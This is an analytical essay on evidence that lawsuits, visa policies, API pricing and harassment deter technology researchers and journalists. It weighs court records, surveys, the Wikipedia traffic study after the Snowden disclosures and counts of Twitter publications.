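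The Coalition for Independent Technology Research sued in March 2026. Facebook had helped prompt its members to organise by shutting out the New York University researchers Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, and by 2026 the coalition had about 500 members in 47 countries. The government replied that the coalition had suffered no injury (Law360, *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al*, 2026).

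At the hearing on 13 May, the government's lawyer said that people who merely advocate content moderation, without ties to a foreign government, have "nothing to fear from this policy". When asked how that fitted the five cases, the lawyer said the government did not have the full records and that it would be unfair to judge the policy by those cases. Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia was not persuaded, because the department itself had presented the five as examples of the policy. On 14 July he suspended the policy until the case ends. He did not rule on whether the department could exclude or deport any of the five, and he accepted that it may act against foreign officials who coerce American platforms.

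The department announced the accusation and the action against the five together, so the link between them is explicit. The effect on people it had not named has to be inferred, and the coalition offered sworn evidence of it. Emma Briant, a British academic at the University of Notre Dame, said that the policy had made her censor her writing and speaking, and that she weighed even invitations within the United States against the risk of detention. The unnamed "Member A" skipped the coalition's 2025 summit in Berlin for fear of being refused re-entry. Others asked the coalition to take their names off its website, and many stopped signing in at its events. The coalition suspended gatherings in the United States. It also planned two parallel summits, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars, so that nobody would have to cross a border.

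The government argued that these were the members' own choices. Boasberg thought the point had "some force, but not enough", because the choices were a predictable response to the policy and Rubio had openly warned people in the field to change course. The link between the policy and these choices is closer than any between Musk's post and the threats to Cummings. Rubio told a whole profession what to stop doing and what would happen if it continued, whereas Musk had not asked anyone to do anything.

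The evidence has limits. The coalition chose its witnesses, and the ruling was preliminary. Many foreign academics had other reasons to fear American border officials in 2025, and the field was also losing funding. The timing partly supports the coalition's account, since the coalition reported that members became less willing to speak candidly at events after the December measures. Member A also said that, without the policy, they would be substantially more likely to return to public work with the coalition.

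The court has since suspended the policy, which partly tests the members' claim that it had silenced them. The two sides then disputed the suspension's scope, and on 4 November the court granted the coalition's request to clarify that it included a disputed paragraph, according to the docket of the US District Court for the District of Columbia. But Boasberg had refused a separate order forbidding the government to use information from the case against members, saying that the remaining risk was hypothetical. If members put their names back on the coalition's reports, that would support their claim. If they stay anonymous, they may have had other reasons to hide, or they may doubt that the suspension will last.

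## What researchers and journalists report: surveys and interviews

In the Media Matters and visa cases, judges read sworn statements from a few people the plaintiffs had chosen. Surveys and interviews reach more people, including some who haven't been sued or threatened, and anonymity lets them admit things they might not put in a court file. The results leave little doubt that many people who study technology are worried and that some have dropped work as a result. They are a poor guide to how many people are affected, because those who answer may differ from those who don't. Commentators have also misreported some of the results, notably those about X.

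### Why researchers dropped studies of X

Twitter was once the easiest large social network to study. Dang reported for Reuters in 2023 that academics had been able to collect about 10 million posts a month for free through its application programming interface (API), which lets software request data directly. In February 2023, a few months after Musk bought the company, Twitter told researchers that free access would end. According to Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don't forget Elon Musk* (2023), the new price for collecting 10,000 posts a month was $100, while plans for large volumes cost between $42,000 and $210,000 a month.

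The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which later challenged the US visa policy, asked researchers what they stood to lose. They listed more than 250 projects, and at least 76 longer-term efforts such as dashboards and software that other people relied on. The Coalition published these figures on 3 April 2023, almost four months before X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), so researchers expected heavy losses before that lawsuit gave them reason to fear legal action from X.

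In September, at Reuters' request, the Coalition emailed a new survey to its members, then more than 300 people, and to mailing lists for academics who study social media or political communication. The survey received 167 responses. Respondents had cancelled 30 projects, stalled 47 and moved 27 to other platforms. Another 47 projects were continuing, though some researchers expected trouble collecting new data. Of the respondents, 104 (62 percent) were concerned about possible legal action over their findings or their use of data.

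Both totals are 104 by coincidence, since one counts projects and the other counts people. A respondent could have lost three projects without fearing a lawsuit. Most respondents said they cancelled or paused their work because of the API changes, as Dang reported. Columbia Journalism Review's *What happened to academic research on Twitter?* (2023), an interview with Josephine Lukito, who helped run the survey, also ties the lost projects to the price of data. Samuel (2025) nevertheless writes in *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action* that researchers cancelled, suspended or altered more than 100 studies of X, "with most citing fear of being sued".

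The effects of price and fear are still hard to separate, because researchers who can't afford the API may turn to scraping, which X accused CCDH of doing. Lukito said some had considered scraping but that Musk's readiness to sue had a chilling effect. One respondent, who was studying how people on X discuss rape, worried about both legal risk and whether data collected without the API would be scientifically valid, and moved the study to another platform. The survey can't show how many projects would have survived if X had raised its prices without suing anyone, but the April list suggests many would have ended anyway.

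A former employee told Reuters that the company had ended free access because it urgently needed revenue and lower costs. If that is right, the price rise was not meant to deter criticism and so was not intimidation. It probably stopped more research than the lawsuit did, and it also affected research unrelated to criticism of X. Lukito pointed out that scholars had lost the means to study expressions of joy on the network as well as hate speech. Botometer, an Indiana University tool for detecting automated accounts, effectively stopped working, although Musk had cited it.

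### What the data costs now

X changed its API prices again in early 2026. *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026) reports that pay-per-use pricing replaced flat plans of $200 and $5,000, and that X's terms describe the new scheme as meant for hobbyists, prototypes and other small-scale uses. TweetScout, a vendor, gives the price as half a cent per post read in *What the X (Twitter) API Actually Costs in 2026* (2026). X's *Usage and Billing* sets a limit of 2 million posts a month, above which customers need an enterprise contract.

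At that rate, 10,000 posts cost about $50, half the 2023 price, so small studies have become cheaper. The monthly maximum costs about $10,000 and yields a fifth of what academics used to collect for free. X's terms set a penalty of $15,000 per million posts for large-scale scraping, three times what the API charges for the same number.

European law may restore some access for researchers. The European Commission fined X in December 2025 partly because X had put obstacles in researchers' way (IRIS Merlin, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to meet its duties on transparency and researchers' access (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months, until January 2027, to carry out the plan (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir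 exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026).

Like X, Meta has reduced access to its data. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow what was spreading on its networks. Samuel notes that the replacement has tighter restrictions and no real-time tracking. Researchers lose data whatever the companies' motives, which are as open to dispute in Meta's case as in X's.

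The number of published studies of Twitter has begun to fall. Murtfeldt (2024), in *RIP Twitter API*, assumed that most studies published in 2023 used data collected before the change, and predicted that the number would fall in later years. An updated count in *RIP Twitter API* covers 33,306 studies from 2006 to 2024. The number published each year grew by roughly 25 percent annually until 2022, did not change in 2023 and fell by 13 percent in 2024. If the earlier growth had continued, the 2024 figure would have been nearly 80 percent higher, though that pace could not have lasted indefinitely. Because the count includes every kind of Twitter study, critical or not, it mostly reflects the loss of data and can't isolate the effect of fear.

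### The Coalition's 2025 report

The Coalition's next survey, for its report *The State of Independent Technology Research 2025*, asked about working conditions in general. It received 91 responses from people on six continents, according to Samuel. Rebekah Tromble, one of the Coalition's founders, announced the main results in *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research*, a message to the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR). Sixty percent of respondents faced barriers to getting the data they needed, 85 percent called funding their most significant challenge, and nearly 70 percent reported safety or security threats.

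With so few respondents, those percentages represent about 55, 77 and 64 people. *Independent tech researchers are under pressure*, by the climate campaign group CAAD, says the report draws on nearly 500 researchers in 45 countries, but TechBullion's *Global Study Flags Alarming Decline in Independent Tech Research* makes clear that this is the size of the Coalition's membership.

The nearly 70 percent figure is also hard to interpret because sources describe it differently. Tromble described these respondents as reporting threats, Samuel as reporting "safety concerns", and TechBullion as reporting personal or professional risks that include harassment, legal threats and surveillance. Someone can have safety concerns without having been threatened. The dangers also varied greatly by country. Respondents in Venezuela said the police had confiscated equipment from people who were just walking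 near protests, and in the Democratic Republic of Congo the danger was armed conflict. These answers are important evidence about the risks of research, but they provide little information about what technology companies do to their critics.

The answers about money may be more relevant. According to Samuel, researchers said that some foundations had stopped funding work on how platforms govern speech because the foundations considered it too "controversial". This supports the suspicion that donors abandoned the Stanford Internet Observatory because its work had become politically dangerous. But the researchers were describing the motives of funders who had turned them down, and the Coalition published the report partly to raise support for the field.

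### Threats against security researchers and journalists

Security researchers look for flaws in software and investigate the criminals who exploit them. Their findings can embarrass a company as badly as a hostile study can. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) reports the results of an online questionnaire completed by 90 of these researchers and 22 journalists. Dissent Doe (a pseudonym) and Whittaker, both journalists who cover the field, ran the questionnaire from 20 December 2025 to 18 January 2026 and publicised it through their websites and social media.

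Seventy-seven percent of the 112 respondents said that somebody had threatened them over their work. The report's figures for legal threats are inconsistent. Its summary gives the share of respondents who had received one as half. Later, the report gives the share who had received a legal threat, or whose employer had, as 69 percent overall, but 52 percent for researchers and 55 percent for journalists. An overall share can't be higher than the shares for both of the groups that make it up.

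The 69 percent most likely refers only to the 86 people who said they had been threatened, which would be about 59 people. Fifty-two percent of 90 researchers and 55 percent of 22 journalists also add up to about 59, or 53 percent of the whole sample. If this is right, slightly more than half of the respondents had faced a legal threat, as the summary says.

Only 8 percent of the people who had faced a legal threat reported a lawsuit, while 79 percent had received a verbal or indirect threat and 69 percent a formal demand or letter. Sixty-three percent said they had never retracted or changed their work because of a legal threat, but the other 37 percent, about 22 people, apparently had. Some said their employer had decided to retract or change the work to avoid a lawsuit, and some had no employer or lawyer to defend them. One news outlet retracted a story to avoid having to reveal a source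 in court.

Doe and Whittaker also asked whether the threat had been justified. They did not publish a count of the answers, which would have helped to distinguish chilling effects from Schauer's benign deterrence.

Threats from criminals had less effect. Thirty-nine respondents had received them, including 25 who had received threats of violence against themselves or their families. Yet 85 percent of the researchers threatened by criminals changed nothing. One reason may be that only six of the 25 people threatened with violence considered the threat credible. A company can easily carry out a threat to sue. This comparison is rough because the figure for legal threats includes journalists, but it suggests that legal threats can be more effective than threats from criminals.

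In answer to a more general question, 49 people, or 44 percent of the sample, said that fear of threats had at some time affected their research or reporting. This is compatible with most people refusing to retract anything, since someone can stand by a published article and then decide not to write the next one. But the question doesn't distinguish threats by companies from threats by criminals and extremists, or a trivial change from an abandoned investigation. It also covers a whole career, and most respondents had worked in the field for at least seven years. The 44 percent is better read as the share who remember being deterred at least once than as a measure of how much work was never done.

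### Undisclosed flaws and the value of a lawyer

Interviews can explain such decisions in more detail. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents over more than three decades. They also interviewed eight professionals, including lawyers, who had together supported thousands of researchers. The interviews took 54 hours and ran from November 2024 to January 2026, according to *Above the Parapets*, a post by disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers.

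Some of the researchers had abandoned projects or whole areas of work because of legal risk, and others had withdrawn talks. Some had found security flaws and told nobody, a practice that Park and Thomas call stockpiling. This leaves the public exposed, because the company can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about and a criminal may find it. Stockpiling also makes the researcher a target. Three people said that strangers had offered them large sums for their stockpiles and their silence. One reported refusing, but admitted to thinking about the offer because the money could have moved a whole family to a safer neighbourhood.

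The disclose.io post says that stockpiling is happening "at scale", which 36 interviews can't establish. The interviews do show that such things happen, and how. In the summary of *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) warn that their analysis is qualitative and that the cases can't be compared quantitatively. In *Research on legal risk experiences*, a message on disclose.io's forum, Park had asked to hear from anyone who had ever had to think seriously about legal risk, whether the experience was good or bad. The invitation was fair, but it would have attracted few people who had never worried about legal risk.

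Contract law was by far the most common worry among Park and Thomas's interviewees. Much essential research may break the terms of service of the system under study, and some of those terms restrict what researchers may publish about it. The interviewees also mentioned defamation, fraud, a US copyright law called the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and the field's best-known legal danger, anti-hacking laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the British Computer Misuse Act. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, had earlier interviewed twenty security researchers, who named the same two US laws as sources of risk (Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*).

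This worry fits what happened to CCDH, since X based its suit partly on its terms of use. A company writes these terms and can change them whenever it likes. Outsiders who test AI models have to work under similar terms. Breaking them is usually a civil matter, so the company can threaten to sue without persuading a prosecutor to act. Interviewees said threats were costly and disruptive even when the legal basis was doubtful and nothing came of them. One, threatened over work done in graduate school, had been too frightened to eat and had lost weight.

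Researchers with their own lawyers described overwhelmingly positive experiences, according to the disclose.io post. One lawyer told Park and Thomas that companies often withdrew as soon as a lawyer appeared for the researcher. Experiences with university lawyers were more negative than positive, and one researcher warned that they "are there to protect the university". People who had worked in both universities and industry generally felt better protected in industry.

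The worked example of the nonprofit shows why a lawyer could make such a difference. Even with an anti-SLAPP law, the group faced an expected cost of $15,000 after receiving a lawyer's letter, against a benefit of $5,000. Suppose its own lawyer charges $2,000 for a firm reply that cuts the chance of a suit from 30 percent to 3 percent. The expected cost, including the lawyer's fee, falls to $3,500, which is less than the benefit, so the group can publish. Without the anti-SLAPP law, the total would be $17,000 and the group would stay silent, so cheap legal advice and a law that ends weak cases early work best together.

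Lawyers may also look more effective than they are. A lawyer is more likely to take a case that looks strong, and a researcher whose lawyer advised giving up may be less eager to talk about it. A fairer test would compare researchers who received similar threats and differed mainly in whether a legal clinic had room for them.

### Harassment and academic careers

*I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* (Doerfler, Forte and colleagues, 2021) is an older study of how abuse, as opposed to legal risk, affects researchers. Its first author interviewed 17 people between August and December 2020, most of them academics and the rest journalists, activists and others close to universities. The team began with personal contacts who had been harassed, asked them to suggest others, and approached people whose cases had been in the news. During the same months, Facebook told one of the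 authors, Damon McCoy, to stop the Ad Observer project. All the authors disclosed that they had experienced some harassment themselves.

Little of the harassment the interviewees described came from technology companies. Their harassers were mostly criminals and extremists they had studied, strangers who objected to research on race or gender, colleagues, and crowds following someone else's lead. The last group is the most relevant to technology's critics. Nine participants described abuse that began after a prominent person or media outlet attacked them on ideological grounds. All nine named attackers on the right, and two also named attackers on the left. This pattern resembles the reaction to Missy Cummings. Some strangers explained in their messages why they were writing, but otherwise the interviewees could only infer the reason.

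Several researchers had changed what they studied. One stopped working on sensitive projects with a team he liked after abuse from users of the message board 4chan, although their paper was among his most cited. A tenured professor avoided writing about how people treat women online, a subject she knew from experience, because she expected another wave of abuse. Others declined to have talks recorded, announced fewer of their speaking engagements or left social media for a time, which reduces the audience for research without reducing the number of papers.

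Fear also affected who did the work and what they studied. One computer science professor chose dull subjects until getting tenure. Some professors kept students off risky projects, and one took the students' usual place as first author on a paper to draw the abuse away from them. One professor had two grant applications rejected, largely because the reviewers saw no plan for keeping students safe. These were responsible decisions, but together they mean fewer young researchers learn to study dangerous subjects.

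After twelve interviews, the team noticed that it had spoken to few junior researchers and few conservatives, so it recruited more of both. Three participants identified themselves as conservatives. A tenured conservative professor accused university administrators of cowardice for giving in to demands to punish someone for an unpopular view. The finding that institutions often fail to protect their staff therefore draws on complaints from more than one political side.

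### Who did not answer

All these studies relied on volunteers, and people with an experience to report are more likely to volunteer. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 have received a threat. If 30 of those 100 answer a survey and 60 of the other 900 do, a third of the answers will report a threat, although the true share is a tenth. Doe and Whittaker expected this bias and were surprised that 23 percent of their respondents had never received a threat. That may be some reassurance, but nobody knows the true figure.

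The absence of people who have left the field would bias the results the other way. A professor of queer art told Doerfler's team that "excellent first rank students" had quit the doctoral programme because they could not face the harassment, but the team did not interview those students. Anyone who gave up studying X after the CCDH lawsuit and changed careers had probably also left the mailing lists the Coalition used to send its survey. No one can say which bias is larger.

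| Study | Answers | Where the researchers looked | Who is probably missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Coalition's 2023 survey, reported by Dang | 167 | The Coalition's members and academic mailing lists | People who had stopped studying social media |
| Doe and Whittaker | 112 | Two security news sites and social media | People who were never threatened, or who had left |
| Park and Thomas | 36 researchers, 8 professionals | Among people with experience of legal risk | People who avoided risky work from the start |
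| Doerfler and colleagues | 17 | Personal contacts, referrals and news reports | Students and junior staff who gave up |

None of these studies had a comparison group either, so they can't show how many of the dropped projects would have ended without any threat.

In *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, Ruediger, McCracken and Barefield (2026) asked 4,003 American academics whether they had avoided certain research topics in the past five years "due to changes in state law or policy". Twenty percent of all respondents said yes, as did 29 percent of those in the 21 states that restrict teaching on subjects such as race and gender. The survey was about governments, not companies, but the higher share in those states gives some idea of how much the laws add to avoidance.

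It also shows how many people report avoiding topics without an obvious cause. If half of the respondents worked in those 21 states, then about 11 percent of the others must have reported it too, for the average to be 20 percent. Some may have recently moved, reacted to other state policies, or interpreted the question loosely. Others may have grown cautious after reading about laws elsewhere, which would be spillover. A survey of only the affected states would have made the full 29 percent look like an effect of the laws.

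The sample is large but unrepresentative. The researchers wrote to 225,663 addresses and analysed answers amounting to less than 2 percent of that number, and a large sample does not correct for bias in who replies. Computer scientists, the respondents closest to technology, were about as likely as social scientists to have avoided a topic, but the sample included only 73 of them.

A better study of X's critics could start with the researchers who wrote the 33,306 studies that Murtfeldt's team counted, including those who have since moved on. It could pick names at random from those who published research about Twitter between 2020 and 2022, ask each what they had planned and what became of it, and put the same questions to people who studied Reddit or YouTube. If fear of X's lawyers has an effect beyond that of the price of data, it should be clearest among researchers who could have kept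 working without the API, such as those who read posts by hand.

### How the four predictions fare

The theories of Schauer and Penney predicted that a threat to one critic would affect others. The surveys support this, though they offer more evidence that others worry than that they stay silent. After X sued CCDH, 104 people who were not parties to the case said they were concerned about legal action. Bond Benton, an academic whose university had published findings on hate speech on Twitter, told Reuters that the suit suggested an "intrinsic liability" in publishing such work. The clearest testimony of a change in conduct comes from a journalist in Doe and Whittaker's survey who had never received a threat from criminals and wrote, "I have avoided writing about certain entities for fear of retaliation". Doe and Whittaker did not report how many of their 49 affected respondents had never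 been threatened, which would best measure the effect of threats on people who did not receive them.

The evidence on whether resources help critics is mixed. Tenure and a personal lawyer both made people bolder. But Doe and Whittaker found no significant difference between employed and self-employed researchers in whether they consulted a lawyer after a legal threat, and some retractions happened because an employer wanted to avoid a fight. An institution may have the money for a defence but decide that one researcher's findings aren't worth the expense. Having someone whose job is to defend them seems to matter more to critics than their employer's wealth.

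Many accounts fit the prediction that critics change their topic, tone or name more often than they stop. Some critics moved to other platforms, dropped a subject, published under an employer's name, or kept quiet about one flaw while looking for others. But surveys of working researchers are almost bound to find this, since anyone who stopped altogether is unlikely to have answered. The survey did record cancellations on X, where respondents had cancelled 30 projects and moved 27, mainly because of the price of data.

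Nobody has properly tested whether fear persists after a victory in court. The Coalition surveyed researchers in September 2023, six months before a judge dismissed X's case against CCDH, and its 2025 survey grouped legal threats with other dangers. Park and Thomas offer a hint from US copyright law. Campaigners won a temporary exemption for good-faith security research, but interviewees said it did not always settle their worries. Some doubted that other improvements would last, because many depend on informal decisions or non-binding guidance. It is reasonable to remain afraid after a temporary reform, so these interviews don't show whether the fear reflects caution or habit.

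These studies contain little sign that threats backfire. Several researchers persevered, and one began studying conspiracy theorists in 2016 despite expecting trouble, but did so because the subject had become too important to leave alone, not in response to a threat. Doe and Whittaker saw no indication in their respondents' comments that threats from criminals had brought more media coverage.

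## Measured changes in behaviour

Someone who says in a survey that fear ended a project may have forgotten that the money was also running out. Records of what people did, such as the pages they read or the papers they published, don't depend on memory or candour. But these records don't show why behaviour changed. To work that out, researchers need something to compare the change with, and most disputes over these studies are about whether they chose the right comparison.

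### Asking companies for permission

Security researchers run much less risk of a lawsuit if a company has agreed to let them test its product. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of how readily companies agree. The team chose one popular product, such as a printer or a drone, from each of 75 companies. It then divided the companies at random among two university professors and two independent researchers, who emailed them to ask permission to look for flaws. The emails were nearly identical, but about half mentioned the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which made no significant difference. Three of the four researchers also sent registered letters to companies that had not replied.

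| Outcome | Professors | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies approached | 38 | 37 |
| Replied | 30 | 6 |
| Gave permission | 13 | 2 |
| Refused outright | 5 | 0 |

The professors were about six times as likely to get permission. The gap shrinks to about four times (13 of 33 companies against 2 of 20) if the count leaves out companies that may never have received the request and exchanges that the team itself ended. Chance would rarely produce a gap of that size. All but two of the 15 companies that agreed set conditions, and four wanted editorial control over the published report.

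When a company ignores a researcher's email, the researcher remains exposed to a later legal claim, even though the silence itself is not intimidation. Companies most often ignored the people who had no university lawyers to defend them. This supports the prediction that critics without institutions are more vulnerable, but the experiment had only two people in each group, and both professors were well known. The companies the professors emailed were also more likely to have a published policy on reports of security flaws, which may have made them readier to agree.

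The team's difficulty in finding volunteers is also evidence. Three of the seven people who agreed to take part later withdrew, at least two of them because they feared retribution from companies that they dealt with or that funded their work, although the study required them only to send emails asking for permission.

The same team surveyed 110 security researchers and hid its question about legal worries among four about other obstacles. Thirty-eight percent agreed that legal concerns had put them off studying a product. Thirteen of the 24 who had received a legal threat agreed, as did about a third of the rest. The last figure, which Doe and Whittaker's survey lacks, suggests that fear spreads well beyond the people threatened. It doesn't show whether those who had not been threatened were reacting to a colleague's experience or simply to the law.

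### Wikipedia after the surveillance disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed the scale of the agency's internet surveillance. In his article *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) examined whether people then read less about subjects that might look suspicious. He chose 48 English Wikipedia articles matching terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb". He counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in all, and had 415 people rate how sensitive each subject was.

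Penney used a method called interrupted time series analysis, which fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

views in month *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × (1 from June 2013, otherwise 0) + *d* × (months since June 2013)

Here *a* is the starting level, *b* the monthly growth before the disclosures, *c* the sudden change in June 2013, and *d* the change in growth afterwards. A sudden chilling effect would make *c* negative, and one that deepened over time would make *d* negative as well.

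Penney excluded the article on Hamas because wars in Gaza had raised its views from about 72,000 in an ordinary month to 1.2 million in July 2014. That surge came a year after the disclosures, so strong curiosity can evidently overcome whatever fear surveillance creates.

| Articles | Change in June 2013 | Later trend |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism | Fell by almost 25% | Growth became decline |
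| The 30 most sensitive of these | Fell by 26% | Growth became decline |
| 23 on domestic security | Fell by 19%, not statistically significant | No significant change |
| 34 on infrastructure | Fell by 2%, not statistically significant | Earlier decline continued |
| All of English Wikipedia | Fell by 15% | Growth continued |

The fall in views of the terrorism articles lasted until the data ended, 15 months after the disclosures began. Penney subtracted the 15 percent fall across Wikipedia and attributed the remaining 10 percentage points to surveillance. That was twice the fall that Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had found in Google searches for sensitive terms.

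The estimate depends heavily on the comparison group. Views of the 30 most sensitive articles fell by only 7 points more than views of the domestic security articles, but by 24 points more than views of the infrastructure articles. After Penney corrected for similarity between neighbouring months, the fall was 25 percent for the sensitive articles and 7 percent for the security articles, which is better evidence of a chilling effect.

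### Objections to the Wikipedia study

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA and used Penney as an expert witness. The Justice Department hired the statistician Alan Salzberg to respond. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he pointed out that monthly views had peaked before May 2013 for 35 of the 48 articles, and in that month for only two. He argued that Penney's model assumed a single break in June 2013 and would show one there even if the decline had begun earlier.

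The dates of the peaks are weaker evidence than they seem, because one news event can set an article's peak. Thirty-seven of the articles peaked in the 17 months before the disclosures, about half of the period. This confirms that interest was lower afterwards but doesn't show when it fell.

A more serious objection is that the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have drawn readers to articles about terrorism for a few weeks, and their interest would have faded by summer even without any fear of surveillance. Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, responded by testing models with the break in March, April, May or June. He also noted that views of the most sensitive articles, including "improvised explosive device" and "car bomb", fell sharply in June. But people curious about the Boston bombs would have looked up the same articles, so that fall fits both explanations.

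Penney's own figures also give reason to doubt that fear caused the fall. If it had, the most sensitive articles should have lost a much larger share of their readers than the others. Views of the 30 most sensitive articles fell by 26 percent. Subtracting those articles from the full set of 47 shows that views of the other 17, nearly all of which people had rated less sensitive, fell by about 23 percent.

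The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker still. Salzberg added figures up to November 2018 and found no long-term decline from the level before the disclosures. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost, noted that Penney had counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. That shift may explain part of the later decline, although the security and infrastructure articles should have lost desktop readers too. If Salzberg's later figures include phone views, those views could hide a lasting fall.

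The study makes it plausible that news of surveillance briefly reduced reading on sensitive subjects, though nobody has established by how much. Critics may be harder to deter than these readers, because dropping a finished report wastes months of work, while skipping an encyclopedia article means giving up very little.

### Papers about Twitter

Publication counts are a closer measure of critics' work. In Murtfeldt and colleagues' count, the number of Twitter studies stopped growing in 2023 and fell in 2024. The loss of free data, fear of the company and declining interest in Twitter could each have contributed, but each should produce a different pattern in the data.

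| What to look for | If price is the cause | If fear is the cause | If interest has moved on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical studies that need millions of posts | Large fall | Small fall | Fall |
| Critical studies of a few hundred posts read by hand | Little change | Large fall | Fall |
| Critical studies that leave the company unnamed | No change | Rise | No change |
| Start of the fall | After February 2023, when the company announced charges | After July 2023, when X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | Gradual |

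The dates are of little use in practice because Twitter's announcement and the lawsuit came almost six months apart, while a study can take a year or more to reach print. The stall in 2023 is more informative. Murtfeldt's team thinks that much of the research published in 2024 still used data collected before free access ended. Papers published in 2023 are even more likely to have done so, so neither price nor fear can easily explain why growth had already stopped. Interest may have been moving elsewhere before the company acted.

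The causes are also linked. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that Twitter also threatened to sue researchers who did not delete the datasets they already held. A scholar who could have kept working on old data for free may therefore have stopped because of the legal threat that accompanied the price rise.

Losing access to data can also do the most harm to critical research, and it can end a project even if the researchers aren't afraid. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) examined whether the company enforced its own rules. It identified advertisements from a data field recording which application had posted each tweet. The researchers lost both that field and their free access while they were still collecting data.

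Researchers may also move to a new subject because its data is available. Lukito told Columbia Journalism Review that many respondents to the 2023 survey were turning to platforms that still offered some access. A fall in Twitter papers and a rise in TikTok papers could reflect the price of data as easily as researchers' interests. Switching platforms is not simple either. In *So Long Twitter, and Thanks for All the Tweets*, Bastos (2026) notes that Twitter data was so prevalent that researchers called the field "Twitter studies", and he considers how far its methods can transfer to other platforms.

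Sorting papers by subject would narrow the possible explanations. Suppose researchers published 200 critical papers a year about a platform and 800 others, and these fell to 120 and 600. The other papers fell by a quarter. If the critical ones had done the same, 150 would remain, so 30 of the 80 missing papers need a different explanation. Fear could explain them, but so could a change like the removal of the advertising field. Fear may also have stopped some researchers whose work wasn't critical from collecting posts without permission, in which case 30 leaves out some of the papers lost to fear.

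Papers about Reddit can also serve as a comparison. Reddit restricted free access to its data soon after Twitter did, according to *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), so those papers should reflect some of the same loss of data but not the direct effect of the CCDH lawsuit. If the number of critical papers fell much more for X than for Reddit, fear would be a more likely cause of the decline.

### Experiments and backfire

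An experiment can remove these competing causes by assigning a risk at random. Penney describes one by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert (2013), who tested whether people behave differently when others might see something embarrassing about them online. They found little sign of a chilling effect. However, participants had chosen whether to accept the exposure, so those who already behaved as others expected may have been the most willing to accept it. The experiment also used the threat of embarrassment, which is much milder than the threat of a lawsuit.

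An experiment could ask participants to write an honest product review and pay them to post it under their own names. Some would first receive a mock letter from a lawyer, others would read that another reviewer had received one, and the rest would see neither. The researchers would record who posted, who softened the review and who removed the product's name. The second group would directly test whether a threat against one reviewer deters others. The stakes would have to be small because exposing volunteers to a real lawsuit would be unethical, so the result might understate the fear that a real one causes.

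Some critics respond to threats with defiance. One of the security researchers surveyed by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues said a legal threat "was meant to scare me into shutting up", and responded by doing the opposite. Others surveyed withdrew articles or dropped a product's name. Measuring whether threats backfire would require tracking a threatened critic's donations, citations and press coverage for a year or two, and comparing them with those of similar critics who were not threatened. It would also require counting what the critic's colleagues published, to detect any effect on them.

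### A study that could isolate intimidation

Neither Penney nor Murtfeldt's team measured what critics of technology companies published before and after someone threatened them. Gamero-Garrido's team observed how companies behaved but did not track what researchers went on to publish. A study to fill this gap would start with threats that have a public date, such as a lawsuit or an agency's demand. Court files are a better source than news reports, which favour dramatic cases. X's lawsuit against CCDH is a poor choice because it came so soon after the price rise. The US visa restrictions on people who work on online speech would be a better choice. The State Department applied them to five named people in December 2025, and a judge suspended the policy in July 2026, so fear should have risen after the first date and eased after the second.

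For each threat, the researchers would list the target's close colleagues and a comparison group of critics who had published at a similar rate about another company. They would collect everything both groups published in the two years before and the two years after the threat, dated by when it first appeared publicly. People who did not know each item's author or date would then record its subject, how serious a harm it alleged and whether it named the company. The estimated effect would be the change among the colleagues minus the change in the comparison group.

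In an invented example, 30 colleagues of a sued critic published 60 reports in the year before the lawsuit and 45 in the year after, while a comparison group went from 60 to 55. The colleagues' output fell by 15 and the comparison group's by 5, so the estimated effect is a loss of 10 reports. Reports naming the company might fall much further, from 50 to 25, while the comparison group's fell from 50 to 46. The estimated loss would then be 21, and a count of all reports would miss about half of it.

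The comparison can mislead in two ways. Companies may sue critics after an unusually productive year, when the critics' output would probably have fallen anyway. Two full years of earlier work would help to reveal this. Critics in the comparison group may also have read about the lawsuit and become more cautious, in which case subtracting the decline in their output would hide part of the effect. Choosing critics in a more distant field reduces that risk but makes the groups less alike.

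The small number of reports is a greater obstacle. Chance would commonly shift the estimate by about 15 reports in either direction, which is more than the estimated effect of 10. Even the loss of 21 reports naming the company would not be conclusive, because chance would commonly shift that figure by about 13. If ten similar threats had the same effect, the combined loss of reports naming the company would be 210, and chance would commonly shift that total by only about 41.

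## AI companies and their outside critics

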